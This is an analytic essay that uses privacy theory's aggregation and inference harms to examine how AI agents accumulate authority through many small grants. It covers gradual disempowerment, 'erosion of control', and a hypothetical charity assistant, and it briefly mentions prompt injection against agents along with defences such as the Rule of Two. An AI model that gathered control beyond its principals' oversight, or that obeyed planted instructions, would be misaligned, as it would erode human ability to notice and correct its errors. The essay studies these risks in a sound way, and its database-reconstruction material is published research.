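# Aggregation and Inference Harms in Privacy Theory as a Model for Accumulated AI Authority

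## What is being compared: small disclosures of data and small handovers of decisions

In privacy theory, an aggregation harm comes from combining pieces of information about a person, none of which would do much damage alone. An inference harm comes from working out a fact that the person never disclosed. Lawyers and philosophers developed both ideas mostly with government files and commercial databases in mind. A newer worry, similar in structure, is that people hand decisions to AI systems a few at a time, for good reasons, and the handovers may add up to a degree of control that nobody meant to give.

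A shopper gives a supermarket her postcode to get a loyalty card, lets a running app record her route, and types a question about back pain into a search engine. She agrees to each of these minor disclosures, but nobody asks whether she agrees to one company holding all of them, along with the several hundred others she made that year. Similarly, a manager lets software file his email, then answer routine messages, then accept meetings. He agrees to every step, but nobody asks whether he wants software to run his working week. Both people agree to a series of small steps without ever deciding whether to accept the combined result.

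The resemblance could be superficial, since data and authority are different sorts of thing and an argument that works for one may fail for the other. But if some of the privacy arguments carry over, people thinking about AI can borrow from several decades of privacy research on when accumulation does harm and how to limit it.

### The basic terms

Personal data is information that relates to an identifiable person, such as a name, a purchase, or a location at a certain time. A profile is a record made by combining many pieces of personal data about one person. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this process aggregation and treats it as a harm in its own right. A bank holds profiles of its own customers, but a data broker is a company that gathers data about people it has no dealings with and sells profiles of them. Those people never made a decision about the broker, only about the shops,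 apps and public offices that the data came from.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. A grant is one handover of a defined kind of decision from a principal to an AI system. "Answer routine enquiries" is a grant because it covers messages that nobody has written yet, whereas "Answer this email" is only an instruction, because it covers a single case the principal already has. Accumulated authority is the control an AI system has through all its grants together, including control that no single grant specifies.

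So a grant corresponds roughly to a piece of personal data, and accumulated authority corresponds to the profile. The main difference is that a data broker works for itself and its customers, whereas an AI assistant is supposed to work for the person who makes the grants. Researchers call an AI system intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. Such a system can still make mistakes, and it can faithfully carry out an unwise wish. The literature on gradual disempowerment gives a reason to doubt that accumulated authority is harmless whenever the system holding it is intent-aligned.

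### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this requires neither deliberate misuse nor a sudden grab for power by a system with bad goals, the two scenarios that dominate writing on AI risk.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, though far from perfectly, and they see two mechanisms behind this. People steer institutions explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them implicitly, because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. In the paper's example, a consumer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all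 find it worthwhile to supply one, and she has money to spend mainly because she too can do work that somebody will pay for. The paper puts consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP and payment for labour at around 60%, so people provide most of the demand and much of the supply. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work likewise has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and it would have much less reason if it lived mainly on taxes from AI profits.

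Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Each time an AI system replaces a person, that dependence shrinks a little, which weakens this reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook this dependence because we have never seen what happens without it.

The steps can continue even if nobody wants the end result. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a rival that chooses suppliers and investments faster by leaving those decisions to AI. AI systems are cheap to copy, while human expertise takes years of training. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and few equivalent costs apply to AI. Expecting automation accelerates it, since firms and individuals stop investing in skills they think machines will soon have, and the resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for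 machines. The pressures also spread between institutions, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of that wealth on shaping policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement.

The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment from a harsher, absolute form. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy in absolute terms, perhaps through capital ownership or a basic income, while their share of economic decisions falls towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food in an economy that no longer serves them. Relative disempowerment is the closer parallel to a privacy problem because it could be hard to notice, since growth figures would look good throughout.

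Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent any of this. The coffee example suggests why, since a system can do what its principal wants while people in general bear the loss. An AI system can run a logistics firm exactly as its owners wish and still deprive the former staff of the wages they spent on coffee and the standing that came from being needed.

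How convincing this is depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people because they need their labour. Someone who thinks that mainly votes, laws and habits keep institutions on people's side will expect the loss of human labour to matter less. As the paper notes, we have never seen institutions without this need. That explains why people might underrate its importance, but it also means that nobody has observed what happens when it is removed. The argument is about mechanisms, and its conclusion is presented as a possibility.

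Gradual disempowerment also differs in scale, because it takes place across whole societies, with millions of principals and no single holder of the lost influence. Accumulated authority, as defined above, can arise inside one office between one principal and one system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mainly about national security, gives an account closer to that scale. Under the heading of erosion of control, it describes AI systems that at first write emails and handle administrative tasks, then coordinate complex projects, then supervise whole departments and manage supply chains too large for any human to follow. Authority passes to the systems through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", and people justify each one by the time it saves or the costs it cuts.

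Hendrycks and colleagues also explain why the steps are hard to reverse. Once AI-run operations set the pace of a business, only more AI can keep up with it. Meanwhile, the people who used to do the work lose the skills they would need to resume it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which a country could in principle switch off, but only by doing itself immense harm. They present this as a scenario, in about a page, and cite no organisation that has gone through the whole sequence, though examples of its early stages are easy to find.

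### Personal agents in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two large companies began offering the public AI agents that have standing permission to act in their users' accounts and keep acting when the users are away. Earlier chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text.

Meta launched its agent, Muse, on September 8, at first only for adults in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse can send email, book travel, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user. It can also make payments through other apps, according to *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (Reuters, 2026), and Meta told the press that it can sell a car (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*). In an essay that Ortutay quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark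 Zuckerberg, foresaw an agent for everyone that works around the clock on its user's relationships, health, career and finances. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026), but that number doesn't measure how many decisions they handed over.

OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that each have their own computer in the cloud. Their tasks include scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared delegating to one with delegating to a chief of staff. A Dot can connect to over 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). On December 2 OpenAI extended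 Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, who pay $20 a month.

That day's announcement, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes the agents as able to take on "ongoing responsibilities", which is close to the definition of a grant. In one example, the Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The Dot does not ask for approval before it starts looking at prices.

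Since December 2, a Dot can also sign in to websites with passwords the user has saved. According to the security site Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the sign-in once, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. A single approval therefore covers any number of visits during that time.

The best first-hand description of how grants of access build up comes from a technology reviewer, Voorhees, in *OpenAI's Dots*. According to the review, a new Dot can use only its own virtual computer, and it asks for further access when a task needs it. Voorhees found the requests natural and well paced, and said they made it easy to get comfortable with letting the agent do more. These are one person's impressions after a few days of use, so they are weak evidence about users in general, but they describe authority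 growing one request at a time, each tied to a task. Voorhees meant this as praise for good design. That may well be right, since an agent that demanded every permission on the first day would be worse on almost any view of security.

Users also keep real controls. According to OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot*, they choose what a Dot may do on its own, can review its work, and can pause it at any time. Few people have comparable control over a data broker, and a fair comparison has to account for that. Most public information about these products, including their controls, comes from the companies that sell them. It is good enough evidence that these grants of authority exist and that ordinary people can make them for the price of a streaming subscription, but it doesn't show how much authority users hand over in practice.

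### A charity and its assistant

Products like these change every few weeks, so an invented case is easier to reason about. Over 18 months, the director of a charity lets an AI assistant do the following, in this order:

1. sort the mail;
2. draft replies;
3. book meetings;
4. summarise the news;
5. renew subscriptions;
6. approve invoices under $200;
7. shortlist job applicants;
8. draft the agenda for the board.

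The director makes each grant separately and for a good reason, usually a shortage of hours. We assume for now that the assistant does each job competently and that no outsider has tampered with it. Neither the director nor the charity's board has ever seen the eight items written down together.

### Testing an analogy

It is tempting to go straight from here to a conclusion. Profiles are dangerous, the list of grants looks like a profile, and therefore the list is dangerous. But an analogy of that sort persuades by resemblance alone, and data has peculiar features that authority may lack. Each privacy argument therefore has to answer the same questions before anyone applies it to the charity:

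1. Which property of data does the argument need?
2. Does authority have that property?
3. If it does not, what survives of the argument?

The last question is included because a failed match seldom defeats an argument completely. A weaker conclusion may still follow, or the same conclusion may follow from another feature of authority. No published work appears to make the full comparison. Privacy scholars supply the arguments about data and writers on AI describe how people lose authority, but the steps from one to the other belong to the comparison itself and need separate scrutiny. A reader can accept everything Solove or Kulveit and colleagues wrote and still reject those steps.

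A worry about leaks shows how the test works. When a company leaks a customer's home address, any number of strangers can hold it at once, and each can misuse it. This worry depends on data being easy to copy, with every copy as good as the original. Authority over a decision cannot be copied this way. A hundred systems cannot each have the final say on the same invoice, though they can all know where the charity's director lives. So the fear of countless simultaneous holders makes little sense for a single decision. The fear that one holder will end up with many different decisions does not depend on copying, so this difference does not weaken it.

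## Aggregation: how harmless pieces combine into a harm

Daniel Solove established aggregation in privacy theory with a book, *The Digital Person* (Solove, 2004), and an article, *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2005). The article sorts privacy problems into collecting information, processing it, spreading it and intruding on people's lives, and it places aggregation under processing. On this view, a company can obtain every piece of information fairly, leak none of it, and still do harm by putting the pieces together.

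Solove argues that combining pieces of information about a person reveals new facts about her, defeats the expectations under which she gave each piece, and gives the holder of the file power over her when she can neither see it nor respond to it. A reader can accept any one of these three claims without the others, and they do not apply equally well when what accumulates is authority rather than data.

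### New facts from old ones

In the book, Solove compares a profile to a painting by Seurat, in which separate dots form a portrait. Some pieces of information also help whoever holds them get more. A Social Security number reveals little about its owner, but because American institutions use it to identify people, it gives access to financial, educational and medical records.

One of the book's cases concerns Tim McVeigh, a decorated Navy veteran with no connection to the Oklahoma City bomber. McVeigh replied to a message about a toy drive from the wrong email account, under an alias, and signed the reply "Tim". The organiser looked up the alias in America Online's member directory and found a subscriber named Tim who lived in Hawaii, worked in the military and had entered "gay" as his marital status. A Navy paralegal then telephoned the company with an invented story, and an employee confirmed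 that the alias was McVeigh's. The Navy tried to discharge him. Solove uses the case to show how carelessly companies treat data, but it illustrates combination equally well, because McVeigh's first name, home state, employer and anonymous profile did him no harm until somebody connected them.

Combining records can also produce false conclusions. Police in Maryland wrongly arrested a woman for burglary, and the state took years to clear the error from its records. Meanwhile, her details spread to a county child protection database. She lost a job as a substitute teacher until she could prove the mistake, and later lost another as a YMCA child care director because she couldn't get the record corrected in time. The new conclusions drawn from a combined file are therefore not always facts, and an employer may act on a wrong one as readily as on a right one.

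### Expectations, and a criminal record made of public entries

People rarely want to keep a fact from everybody. An employee may complain about her boss to a colleague without expecting the boss to hear of it. The *Taxonomy* includes this kind of expectation in its definition of aggregation. According to the passage reproduced in Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, combined information can reveal new facts about a person "that she did not expect" others to know.

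The best-known legal support for this idea is the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, which held that a person can have a privacy interest in a compilation of mostly public records. Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask the FBI for a man's rap sheet, the compiled list of his arrests, charges and convictions. Most entries on a rap sheet are already public in the records of local courts and police stations.

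The Court held that he did. It saw a "vast difference" between the records that someone might find by diligently searching courthouses, county archives and police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information" (quoted in Solove 2026, *Against Privacy Essentialism*). It ruled that the FBI could withhold the compilation.

This reasoning depends on how much effort the search took. Nobody had promised the man secrecy, but he could reasonably expect to be left alone because anyone searching had to travel from one archive to the next. A computer removed that difficulty without changing any of the entries.

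However, the ruling interpreted one statute and concerned the release of a file to outsiders, while the FBI went on holding the file. The ruling supports the view that a compilation differs from its entries, but it offers little help to anyone who wants to stop the compiling.

It was also, according to Solove, a rare exception to the secrecy paradigm, his term for the assumption that information stops being private once anyone else has it. American privacy torts, the civil wrongs for which one person can sue another, also fit the problem badly, because they mostly require a highly offensive act and each act of collecting is small. In *Dwyer v. American Express*, which Solove discusses in the book, cardholders sued the company for selling their names to merchants. The court answered that an individual name has value only as part of a list, and that the company had created this value by categorising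 and combining names. The judges had noticed aggregation, but they treated it as a reason to reject the claim.

### Kafka's court

Solove thinks that comparing commercial databases to George Orwell's *1984*, as writers used to do, misses most of what is wrong with them. In the novel, a government watches everyone to make them obey. Marketers want to sell things and have little interest in anyone's secrets. Much of the data is dull, and computers process most of it without a person ever looking. If the harm were being watched, a record of someone's soap purchases would hardly matter.

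He proposes Franz Kafka's *The Trial* instead. Officials come to Joseph K.'s room one morning and tell him he is under arrest, but they cannot tell him why, and then they leave. A court has assembled a dossier on him that he may not read. He spends the novel looking for somebody who can explain the case. A painter who knows the court tells him that it never loses a document and that any judge may one day reopen the file. In the end, two men come for him at night and execute him.

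Solove compares databases to Kafka's court because both involve power over people that needs no plan behind it, though the harm databases do is less severe. The court shows no wish to control Joseph K. and barely seems interested in him. Solove traces the power of databases to "a web of thoughtless decisions made by low-level bureaucrats" and to rigid routines that exclude the people concerned. One bank refused credit cards to literature, history and art students because it assumed they would not repay their debts. The students could not dispute the policy because nobody outside the bank knew of it until the press reported it.

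Solove's hardest case to classify is *Doe v. SEPTA*. An employee of a Pennsylvania transport authority had HIV and had told only two doctors at work. The pharmacy chain that supplied the staff's medicines then mistakenly sent the employer a report with patients' names on it. An official became curious about one drug and asked the two doctors about it, and one of them told the employee about the inquiry. He kept his job and was even promoted. The appeals court found no violation of his constitutional right to privacy because the official had spoken only to people who already knew. For Solove, the injury was that the man could no longer tell who knew, what his employer thought of him, or how anyone might use the information. Solove and his main critic disagree about whether that is a privacy harm, or a harm at all.

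### Is a file a harm before anyone uses it?

Ryan Calo, also a legal scholar, wants a definition of privacy harm that can rule things out. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, Calo (2010) divides nearly all privacy harms into two categories. A subjective harm is the unwanted perception of being observed, such as the distress of tenants who find their landlord's hidden microphone. An objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person, and identity theft is the clearest example. Calo likens the two to assault, which in law is the apprehension of unwanted contact, and battery, which is the contact itself.

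A file that its subject doesn't know about, and that nobody has used against her, falls into neither category. Calo accepts this, writing that a risk of privacy harm is no more a privacy harm than "a chance of ...". He also accepts that the imbalance of power Solove describes is real, but he classes it as an injury to trust and social cohesion rather than a privacy harm. He imagines a police force that watches people without cause, hands out undeserved fines and beats suspects. Together these acts destroy the neighbourhood's trust in the police. That loss is serious, and unjustified watching helps cause it, but it would be odd to call the loss itself a harm of surveillance.

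The two scholars disagree less than they seem to. The man in *Doe* felt that others were observing him, so Calo's subjective category would cover his distress. Calo's suggested measure of subjective harm also accounts for accumulation, because it multiplies how much a person dislikes being observed by how much observation there is. Someone may mind a street camera very little, say 2 on a scale of 10. If cameras cover the whole city and store everything, the amount of observation scores 10 and the harm is large, even though no single camera is worth complaining about.

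It is still disputed whether a file that no one has seen or used harms anyone. Solove answers that there is often no single harmful act to find. When reporters camp outside someone's house and follow her everywhere, her life becomes unbearable, though no individual reporter may have done anything very objectionable. This is a good reply for harms that have already happened, but it doesn't show that an unused file has harmed anyone, and on that narrow point Calo seems right. Even so, the aggregation argument can still support precautions against the risk of harm. People take precautions against burns, and Calo himself defends laws that make companies report data breaches before any thief has used the data. If an unused file is a risk, its critics need to estimate how likely and how bad the misuse would be, but they can still ask for limits on it.

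### The missing test

Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, make a different complaint, about the taxonomy as a whole. Solove includes whatever courts, officials and scholars already recognise as a privacy problem. Angel and Calo think this amounts to asking whether the right people use the word "privacy", and leaves open whose opinion should count. They point out that a police drone at an apartment window, a price that varies with a neighbourhood's ethnic make-up, or a farm robot with cameras would all be accepted as topics at a privacy conference. A fake news headline on TikTok would seem out of place there, and they think nobody can explain why.

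Calo made the point earlier with a medical example. Heartburn and a skin burn are both painful, and both have "burn" in their names. A doctor who relied on that resemblance would prescribe ointment for heartburn.

Solove replies with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that the things we call games share no single feature, yet we recognise them by overlapping similarities, as we recognise members of a family. He argues that privacy problems are related in the same way, so the concept has limits even though they are blurred. He adds that his critics never name an item the taxonomy should drop. Their examples of trouble are manipulation by algorithms and discrimination based on personal data, which scholars added later, and he is glad they did. He cares more about whether people recognise a problem and deal with it than about how they label it.

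That is a fair defence of a classification, but we can't infer from a family resemblance that the remedies for dossiers would also work on accumulated authority. The aggregation argument doesn't depend on the taxonomy, because any damage from combining files occurs whether or not anyone can define privacy.

Soon after the article came out, Ann Bartow also argued in *A Feeling of Unease About Privacy Law* (2006) that the taxonomy has "too much doctrine, and not enough dead bodies". She preferred the comparison with Kafka, whose hero dies, and thought Solove had drifted back towards Orwell by describing the harms mostly as unease and self-censorship. She also found it impossible to separate the harms of aggregation from those of identification, which means connecting information to a particular person. The McVeigh case supports her second point, since the damage came both from joining the facts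 and from attaching them to a name.

*The Digital Person* describes the murder of Amy Boyer. A man bought her Social Security number from an information broker, then her work address, and went to her workplace and shot her. But this is an awkward example of aggregation, because the address alone was enough to lead him there. The cases in which combining information did the damage, such as McVeigh's and the Maryland teacher's, involve lost jobs and disrupted careers. Those are serious harms, and they are a better guide than Boyer's murder to what the argument can support.

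### Grants that complete each other

Solove's claims are about information, and the charity from the previous section is a convenient place to try them on authority.

Facts about the same person combine because a computer can match them by name or number. Two grants of authority, by contrast, combine when one supplies or checks what the other acts on. Such grants are complementary, meaning that together they give control over a process that neither controls alone.

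The charity's assistant sorts the mail and approves invoices under $200. If it only sorted the mail, it could misplace a bill, but the director would still decide whether to pay. If it only approved invoices, it would handle only bills the director had already seen. With both permissions, the assistant decides whether a letter counts as a bill, whether the director sees it, and whether the charity pays it.

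Suppose a supplier accidentally sends each month's $180 bill twice, and the assistant, though competent, mistakes the duplicate for a second order. The supplier's yearly statement would reveal the overpayment, but it also comes in the mail, and the assistant files it as routine. The charity loses $2,160 in a year, though no payment exceeds the limit and nobody has stolen anything or disobeyed an instruction. When the director still opened the mail, the same mistake would probably have lasted only a month or two.

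Combining grants of authority can create new powers, much as combining facts about a person can reveal new ones. Such a combination is superadditive, meaning that the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, and one can roughly quantify it. But this happens less widely with authority than with facts. Any two facts about a person might prove revealing when put in one file, whereas an assistant that both renews subscriptions and shortlists job applicants is hardly more powerful than two assistants that do one each, because the tasks have almost nothing to do with each other. The number of grants therefore matters less than which of them are used in the same process.

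### Coverage

Grants can also combine without being used together in any process. People usually discover a mistake in one part of their work through another part. For example, a supplier complains at a meeting, a rejected applicant writes to ask why, or a trustee wonders why a subject has disappeared from the agenda. Coverage is the extent to which an AI system's grants include the places where the principal could notice an error.

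At the charity, coverage grows unevenly. After the first grant, the director no longer reads all the mail but still writes the replies, and so still reads the letters that need one. The second grant removes some of that reading. The grants for news summaries and meetings matter less because few errors come to light there. The last grant, drafting the board's agenda, makes mistakes in the other seven areas harder to find, though it sounds the most harmless of the eight because a draft commits nobody to anything. To write an agenda, the director had to go through several months of work and ask what had gone wrong, and this was the only regular occasion for looking at everything.

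As with a dossier, the last pieces of a system's coverage can matter more than the first. A complete dossier is dangerous because it exposes a person to whoever holds it, whereas complete coverage is dangerous because it keeps the principal from learning about the system's mistakes.

An assistant seldom controls all the information that reaches a charity's director. The charity also has bank statements, perhaps an auditor, and people who talk to one another. An assistant that logs everything it does may leave the director better informed than a human secretary would. This objection has some force, but how much depends on whether the director reads the log directly or asks the assistant to summarise it.

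### Broken expectations and people outside the arrangement

The claim about expectations applies less neatly to AI authority. People whose data a broker holds don't know what the broker has combined, whereas the charity's director made all eight grants of authority and could list them in five minutes, so nothing was hidden. But whether each grant was sensible depended on the others. It was safe to let software approve small invoices because a person opened the mail, and safe to let software sort the mail because a person paid the bills. Making both grants removed the human checks that made each one safe. Whether someone who agreed to each step also agreed to the result is a question about consent.

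*Reporters Committee* suggests a closer parallel. The work of searching archives protected the man with the rap sheet. Organisations have had a similar protection, which few of them designed. One clerk didn't have time to open the mail, vet the applicants, pay the bills and prepare the board papers of a large institution, so the work went to several people, who noticed each other's mistakes. Software that can do all of it removes that limit without any change in the rules, just as the computerised summary removed the trip to the courthouse. The parallel is weaker for small organisations, many of which have always relied, sometimes to their regret, on one trusted administrator for nearly everything.

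The comparison to Kafka's Joseph K. fits the director poorly, because the director chose the assistant, can question it, and can revoke its authority, in whole or in part, within the day. Users of commercial agents such as OpenAI's Dots have comparable controls. Whether a loyal, easily dismissed agent does any harm merely by holding authority is a separate dispute.

The description fits the people affected by the assistant's decisions much better. A job applicant whom it leaves off the shortlist never granted it any authority and may not know that software read her application. If she writes to ask for a reason, the assistant sorts her letter and drafts the reply. A director who sees only the shortlist has no reason to think about her. She faces a process she cannot see or answer, and it arose as Solove describes, through a series of convenient decisions by people who meant her no harm. Here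 the privacy argument applies to authority almost unchanged, but it does so because she resembles the subject of a file. A human assistant with the same eight duties could have put her in the same position.

### What accountants already knew

Auditors already know this problem where money is concerned. Businesses have long divided sensitive work so that no employee can carry out a whole transaction alone, a practice called separation of duties.

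In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, a security specialist at an accounting firm, brought the practice into the theory of computer security. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that military systems existed chiefly to prevent disclosure, whereas businesses cared more about integrity, which meant stopping people from changing records improperly, through fraud or error. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, another records the invoice, and another authorises the payment. Someone who can do all four can order from a company that doesn't exist and pay it for goods that never come, but dividing the steps among four people means the fraud requires a conspiracy.

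Clark and Wilson's model turns this into a rule that a computer can apply. The system stores a list of which user may run which program on which data, and someone has to certify that the list as a whole keeps incompatible duties apart. A permission that is acceptable by itself can therefore fail certification because of another permission the same user already has. This limits accumulated authority, and Clark and Wilson arrived at it by thinking about bookkeeping, without drawing on privacy theory.

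Designers of AI agents arrived at similar rules in 2025, for a different reason. An agent that reads messages or web pages may mistake text planted by a stranger for instructions from its principal. In June the software developer Simon Willison warned against giving one agent what he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October, lists three properties: handling untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent should have at most two of them within a session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place.

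Meta's rule would require the charity to supervise the assistant by the third of the eight grants, long before the assistant has any say over money. By then, sorting the mail exposes it to strangers' text and confidential letters, and booking meetings lets it send messages and change calendars. The example has so far excluded tampering by outsiders, but a real charity could not ignore that danger.

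### What privacy theory adds

Privacy theory adds almost nothing to the analysis of complementary grants. Accountants have learned from actual frauds which duties in purchasing and payroll are incompatible, and they can state their rules precisely enough for a computer to enforce. An auditor is therefore a better first source than Solove for someone worried about an assistant that handles both the bills and the payments.

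Separation of duties works within one process at a time, so it doesn't limit how many processes an assistant takes part in. An assistant could hold a single step in purchasing, another in hiring and another in preparing for the board, and satisfy every rule about incompatible duties, while its principal gradually lost sight of all three areas. The Rule of Two wouldn't solve this problem either, because it limits what an agent can touch during a session and doesn't limit how much of an organisation's work passes through the agent over a year. Solove's insistence on looking at the whole file, including its dull parts, suggests looking at the whole set of grants too, though it provides no threshold for how much of the organisation's work is too much.

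The privacy argument also covers people the other rules leave out. Separation of duties protects the organisation from its staff, and the rules for agents protect the principal from strangers. Neither gives the rejected applicant a way to find out what happened to her or to dispute it. Solove's reading of Kafka is mainly about this kind of participation in decisions about oneself.

Clark and Wilson's division of duties relied on the fact that four people seldom make the same mistake and must conspire to commit the same fraud. Two copies of one AI model may misread the same invoice in the same way without conspiring, so giving the mail to one copy and the payments to another provides less protection than dividing them between two people. A small charity may also have nobody else to give the work to. Accountants usually handle this with an outside check, such as a trustee who reads the bank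 statements every quarter. To address coverage as well, the statements should reach the trustee directly from the bank, by a route the assistant doesn't handle.

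## Calculating how small parts add up

Solove explains why a file can be more harmful than its individual entries, but he gives no way to calculate how much more. Computer scientists have worked out such a calculation for one kind of disclosure, the publication of statistics about groups of people.

Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of its 20 employees in May. One employee then leaves, and in June the firm publishes the average for the remaining 19. Neither average alone reveals anyone's pay. But if nobody's pay changed in between, anyone can multiply each average by the number of staff and subtract the June total from the May total to get the exact salary of the person who left.

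### Differential privacy

The firm could prevent this by adding a random amount, called noise, to each average before publishing it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a standard for how much noise is enough. Let D be a database and D′ the same database without one person's record. Let M be a procedure that produces a partly random result from a database. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

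P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely as it would have been without that record. The number ε is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that Ann's record is in the database can become at most 52.5% sure of it by reading the result.

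To publish a count with ε = 0.1, a statistician can add noise that shifts it up or down by 10 on average. This hardly matters for a city with 40,000 tenants, but it makes the count useless for a street with 12.

The guarantee holds whatever else the reader of the statistics knows. That makes it useful against aggregation, because the publisher doesn't have to guess which other files somebody might combine with the published figures.

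### Adding up the privacy loss

When an organisation publishes several results from the same database, the factors multiply. Two releases with ε = 0.1 each give e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2. In general, k releases at ε each have a combined ε of at most kε, a rule called basic composition. A hundred releases at 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 10. The rule holds even if somebody chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

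Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, also give a tighter bound that Dwork and colleagues had proved in 2010, known as advanced composition. The total is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ is, roughly, a small probability that the bound fails. With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the square root is about 48, so the left-hand term is 4.80. The other term is 10 × 0.105, or 1.05. The total is about 5.85.

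The total is lower because the noise is random. Some answers make it look as if Ann's record is in the database and others make it look as if it isn't, so they partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. The square-root term measures how far the walk is likely to stray, and the other term measures its slight average drift towards the truth. With these values of ε and δ, advanced composition gives the lower total only for more than 28 releases. At 400 releases, it gives about 13.8, while basic composition gives 40.

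Even 5.85 is a weak guarantee. It lets one person's record make a result about 350 times as likely, and a reader who began with even odds could end up 99.7% sure. So, in line with the aggregation argument, a hundred releases that each reveal almost nothing might together reveal almost everything. This is the worst case, and real readers may learn much less.

Kairouz and colleagues then calculated the exact worst-case total privacy loss. Mathematicians still find lower totals when they know more about the noise, as the survey of earlier results in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) shows.

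An organisation can use these rules to keep a privacy budget. It sets a total in advance, deducts the privacy loss from each release, and stops publishing when the budget is used up. The theory doesn't say how large the total should be. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) reports that early theoretical work suggested values such as 0.1 or 0.01, while practitioners have preferred 1 to 8 because smaller values would make their statistics too inaccurate. Lawyers also have to decide where to set limits, with less mathematics to help them.

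### Rebuilding a database from its totals

Three years before differential privacy was introduced, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed why a limit of this kind is unavoidable. Anyone who gets sufficiently accurate answers to enough questions about a database can rebuild most of it.

A hypothetical database records one secret yes or no for each of 1,000 people. An attacker can ask how many people in any group are a yes, and every answer is within 10 of the true count. The attacker then looks for any list of 1,000 guesses whose count for each group asked about is within 10 of the answer. The true list fits, so at least one exists.

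Any list the attacker finds can be wrong about at most 40 people, so it must be right about at least 96%. The true count for the group it wrongly marks as yes is zero, so the answer for that group was at most 10. The list counts every member of the group as a yes, and its count must be within 10 of that answer, so the group has at most 20 members. The same reasoning limits the group wrongly marked as no to 20.

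This attack needs an answer for every possible group, and 1,000 people form far too many groups to ask about. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, an attacker needs to ask only somewhat more questions than there are people, chosen at random, and an ordinary computer can do the calculation. To be safe, a database holder must either give less accurate answers or answer fewer questions.

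### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, almost 500 for every resident. Many described single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, some of which have one inhabitant. To protect privacy, the Bureau swapped some households' records between places before making the tables. It assumed that combining people's data in tables would provide most of the remaining protection. It had much stricter rules for individual records, releasing only a sample and identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

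Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption at the Census Bureau. They took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and treated every published number as an equation about the people in a block. A standard optimisation program searched for records of sex, age, race and ethnicity that satisfied all the equations at once. In one South Dakota block with a single resident, a reader could do this by hand, because one table gives his race, another gives his sex and age group, and another shows that he isn't Hispanic. In an Alabama block with 16 residents, exactly one set of 16 records fits the tables.

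In 70% of inhabited blocks, only one set of records fit the tables when age was divided into 38 groups. These blocks tend to be small, so they contain only 97 million people, a little under a third of the population. An attacker can identify them without any confidential data. The total grew as more tables were used. With 32 sets of tables, 83 million people lived in blocks with a unique solution, and two more sets, both about race, added 14 million.

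Reconstructed records have no names. To add names, Abowd and colleagues matched the records by block, sex and age to commercial files from around 2010, then checked the results against the real census answers. They found a possible match for 166 million people and got race and ethnicity right for 68 million of them, or 41%. The commercial files were poor, and when the attack used accurate names, addresses and ages from the census itself, it was right for 78% of 268 million matches.

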